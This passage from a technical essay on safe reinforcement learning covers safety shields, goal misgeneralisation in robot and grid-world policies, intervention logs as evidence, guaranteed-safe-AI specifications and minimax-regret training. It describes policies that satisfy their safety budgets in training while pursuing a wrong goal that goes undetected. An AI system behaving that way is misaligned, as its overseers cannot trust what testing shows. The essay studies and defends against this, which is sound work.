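A policy's dependence on its shield does no harm while the shield stays in place. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained under an ideal filter can eventually perform as well as the best policy that obeys the safety constraint, provided the same filter stays on in deployment. An ideal filter prevents every violation and restricts the agent no more than necessary. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) makes use of this dependence, since its robot policies learn tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides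 by their filter.

An engineer should treat removing or replacing the shield as a new deployment, because tests with the shield on don't show what the policy would do without it.

### Whether learned avoidance carries over

A policy fine-tuned under a cost budget can also misgeneralise what it has learned to avoid. Suppose that throughout fine-tuning the loading area is at the south end of the building and has a yellow floor. The robot could meet its budget by avoiding the loading area, the south end or yellow floors. If the loading area then moves to the north end, where the floor is grey, only the first habit will still keep the robot out of it.

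Some variety in training might not reveal the difference. Suppose the loading area is in the new place on 2 per cent of training deliveries, and a robot that avoids the south end enters the loading area on every one of them. Its average cost is 0.02 entries per delivery, well within a budget of 0.05, so the multiplier does not rise. When the area moves permanently, the robot enters it on every delivery. A policy can therefore meet this budget while failing every time in situations that make up no more than 5 per cent of training.

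In several experiments, agents that had learned to avoid dangers failed to avoid them in new conditions. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, trained agents in 5-by-5 grids with one goal cell worth 1 point and one lava cell worth −1 point. Only the layouts changed in testing, while the dangers and the effects of each action stayed the same. After training on 1,000 layouts, a standard agent still moved onto the lava in some new ones. Averaging nine networks or adding a learned classifier that blocked dangerous actions reduced these accidents significantly. However, when trained on more than 100 layouts, agents with the classifier solved fewer new grids than the standard agent, possibly because the classifier blocked too many safe moves.

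In a simplified version of CoinRun with lava, similar methods made no significant difference. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is because the agent falls into the lava several steps after it jumps, when it can no longer change course.

Those agents learned from a fixed penalty, but algorithms with cost budgets also fail in new conditions. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained eight algorithms, including PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, to recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated diabetes patients. Policies that met the constraints in training often violated safety requirements with new patients, across three forms of diabetes and treatment and three age groups.

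Kwon and colleagues then added a shield that predicts each patient's blood glucose after the policy's top-ranked actions. It increased the time patients spent in the healthy glucose range by 13 to 14 per cent for PPO-Lagrangian and CPO. The shield improves safety but does not guarantee it, because it relies on a learned model and only lowers the probability of actions the model predicts are unsafe. It also switches off its predictions when glucose is between 60 and 80 milligrams per decilitre, because small errors in that range caused repeated overcorrections.

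The number of hazards can matter too. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) reports that competing methods trained with three agents did not stay safe when more agents shared the same space. Its own method, which builds the constraints into a controller, remained safe.

None of these experiments shows that a policy had learned to avoid the wrong thing. The new patients respond differently to insulin, so a policy with the right aim could still choose the wrong dose. An agent that moves onto lava may have misread an unfamiliar layout. A clearer test would follow the CoinRun design. Researchers would train a policy with a cost that always coincides with some other feature, then separate the two and check whether the policy competently avoids that feature while incurring the cost.

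### Interventions as evidence

The number of interventions in a shield's log is a poor guide to whether a policy is pursuing the wrong goal. A robot with the right destination but an outdated route tries to take the short route on 80 per cent of deliveries, and the shield blocks it each time. The robot that wrongly takes every parcel to the last bay may never trigger an intervention.

The robot's behaviour after an intervention is more informative. If the shield blocks the short route and the robot reaches the correct bay by another, the shield has changed only its route. If the robot keeps returning to the same boundary with parcels for different bays, its goal probably lies beyond that boundary, though a faulty map or a looping policy could also cause this pattern.

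Deliberately changing the environment gives stronger evidence of which goal a policy is pursuing. Langosco and colleagues identified the CoinRun agent's goal by moving the coin and then opening the wall. Each change separated two explanations that had predicted the same behaviour. An engineer can do the same in a simulator by changing only the label on a parcel. If the robot's route never changes, the policy is not using the label.

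The policy could also request help when it is uncertain. Kenton and colleagues trained five agents separately in their simplified CoinRun and used the average and spread of the agents' value estimates to predict falls into lava. Including the spread improved predictions one step ahead for agents trained on 10 levels. It helped less for predictions 10 steps ahead and for agents trained on 25 levels.

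This method detects unfamiliarity or disagreement, but a policy can pursue the wrong goal without either. Langosco and colleagues found the same wrong goals in agents trained from different random starting weights. Five agents that have all learned to run to the right may agree with each other as they run past the coin.

### Broader rules and larger models

One response to harms that the constraints leave out is to specify more of them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general framework with three parts: a world model that describes how a system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification under the world model. A worst-case shield has a similar structure on a smaller scale. With a broad enough specification and world model, such a proof could cover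 the blocked fire exit and the misdelivered parcel as well as the loading area.

The idea is attractive because the proof would hold whatever goal the policy had learned. Progress could also be gradual, since adding a harm to the specification prevents the policy from causing it within the model. The specification could list permitted outcomes instead of forbidden ones, so that unforeseen plans are blocked by default. Arbital recommends the same approach for capable systems, which would choose from approved categories of strategy.

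Broad specifications are hard to write correctly. Arbital's example is the word "poisonous", which is simple for a person to use but covers an extremely complicated set of molecules. A rule against "harm" in a warehouse would have to cover crushed parcels, blocked exits, frightened workers and much else. A list of permitted outcomes does not avoid the problem, because someone has to decide which outcomes belong on it, and a short list would let the robot do very little.

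A broader rule would also need a larger world model. The shield for the hot-water tank is small because its rule concerns only the water level and the valve. A rule about frightened workers needs a model of how people react to robots, and no one can list every possible reaction with the confidence that a worst-case proof requires. Once a rule is broad enough, writing the rule and the model becomes as difficult as specifying the task itself.

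These objections apply most strongly to a specification meant to cover every harm, but they do not undermine proofs that cover a few severe, well-understood harms, such as collisions or overheating. A broader shield against those harms is useful even if the policy's goal remains unknown.

### Training against the wrong goal

Correcting the goal itself requires training to include situations where the intended goal and its substitute lead to different behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call these *distinguishing levels*. For the delivery robot, they are deliveries to any bay except the last.

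If deliveries to bays other than the last are rare, ordinary training provides little incentive to correct the goal. Suppose a correct delivery earns 10 points and 1 per cent of training parcels are for those other bays. A robot that always drives to the last bay then loses only 0.1 points per delivery on average, which may be too little to change the policy.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead aim to minimise the largest *expected regret*, which is the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return that the policy earns there:

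$$G(\pi,\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi',\theta) - V(\pi,\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the level and $V$ is the expected return. An adversary selects the training levels with the highest regret. For the delivery robot, it would select only parcels for other bays, where the regret is 10 points, so the loss from ignoring labels would be a hundred times larger.

They prove a result for each kind of training, covering policies that score within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Under ordinary training, such a policy can fully pursue the wrong goal if distinguishing levels make up at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the training levels. Under minimax regret, every such policy also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in use, whatever the mix of levels. The proof assumes that the policy can observe which level it is in, and the guarantee is slightly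 weaker if it cannot.

The experiments used three grid worlds in which a mouse searches a maze.

| Intended goal | Substitute goal | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | Go to the top left corner | About 10% |
| Reach the cheese | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Open chests with keys | Collect keys | About 10% |

The 2 per cent that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule. In the maze with the corner, all the regret-based methods learned the right goal with 1 per cent of distinguishing levels, and some needed less. The most advanced method, which also edited levels to create similar ones and used the exact best return for each level, succeeded in all three mazes with every positive share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 0.001 per cent.

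Exact regret is rarely available outside such simple worlds. When the same method had to estimate the best return from the agent's own past results, it did worse than ordinary training in the maze with keys and chests. Chests were scarce in the maze's distinguishing levels, so the agent seldom achieved a high return by chance, and the adversary underestimated how much better the agent could have done. Most of the methods also failed when distinguishing levels were too rare to find. If the original training set had none, the method succeeded only if its edits could create them.

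Regret-based training also needs a reward that is correct in the distinguishing levels. If the simulator rewarded every delivery to the last bay, whatever the label, the robot's mistake would produce no regret for the adversary to detect. An engineer could also run the search for high-regret situations in a simulator without changing the policy, to find where the policy does badly at its task before deciding whether a shield is enough.
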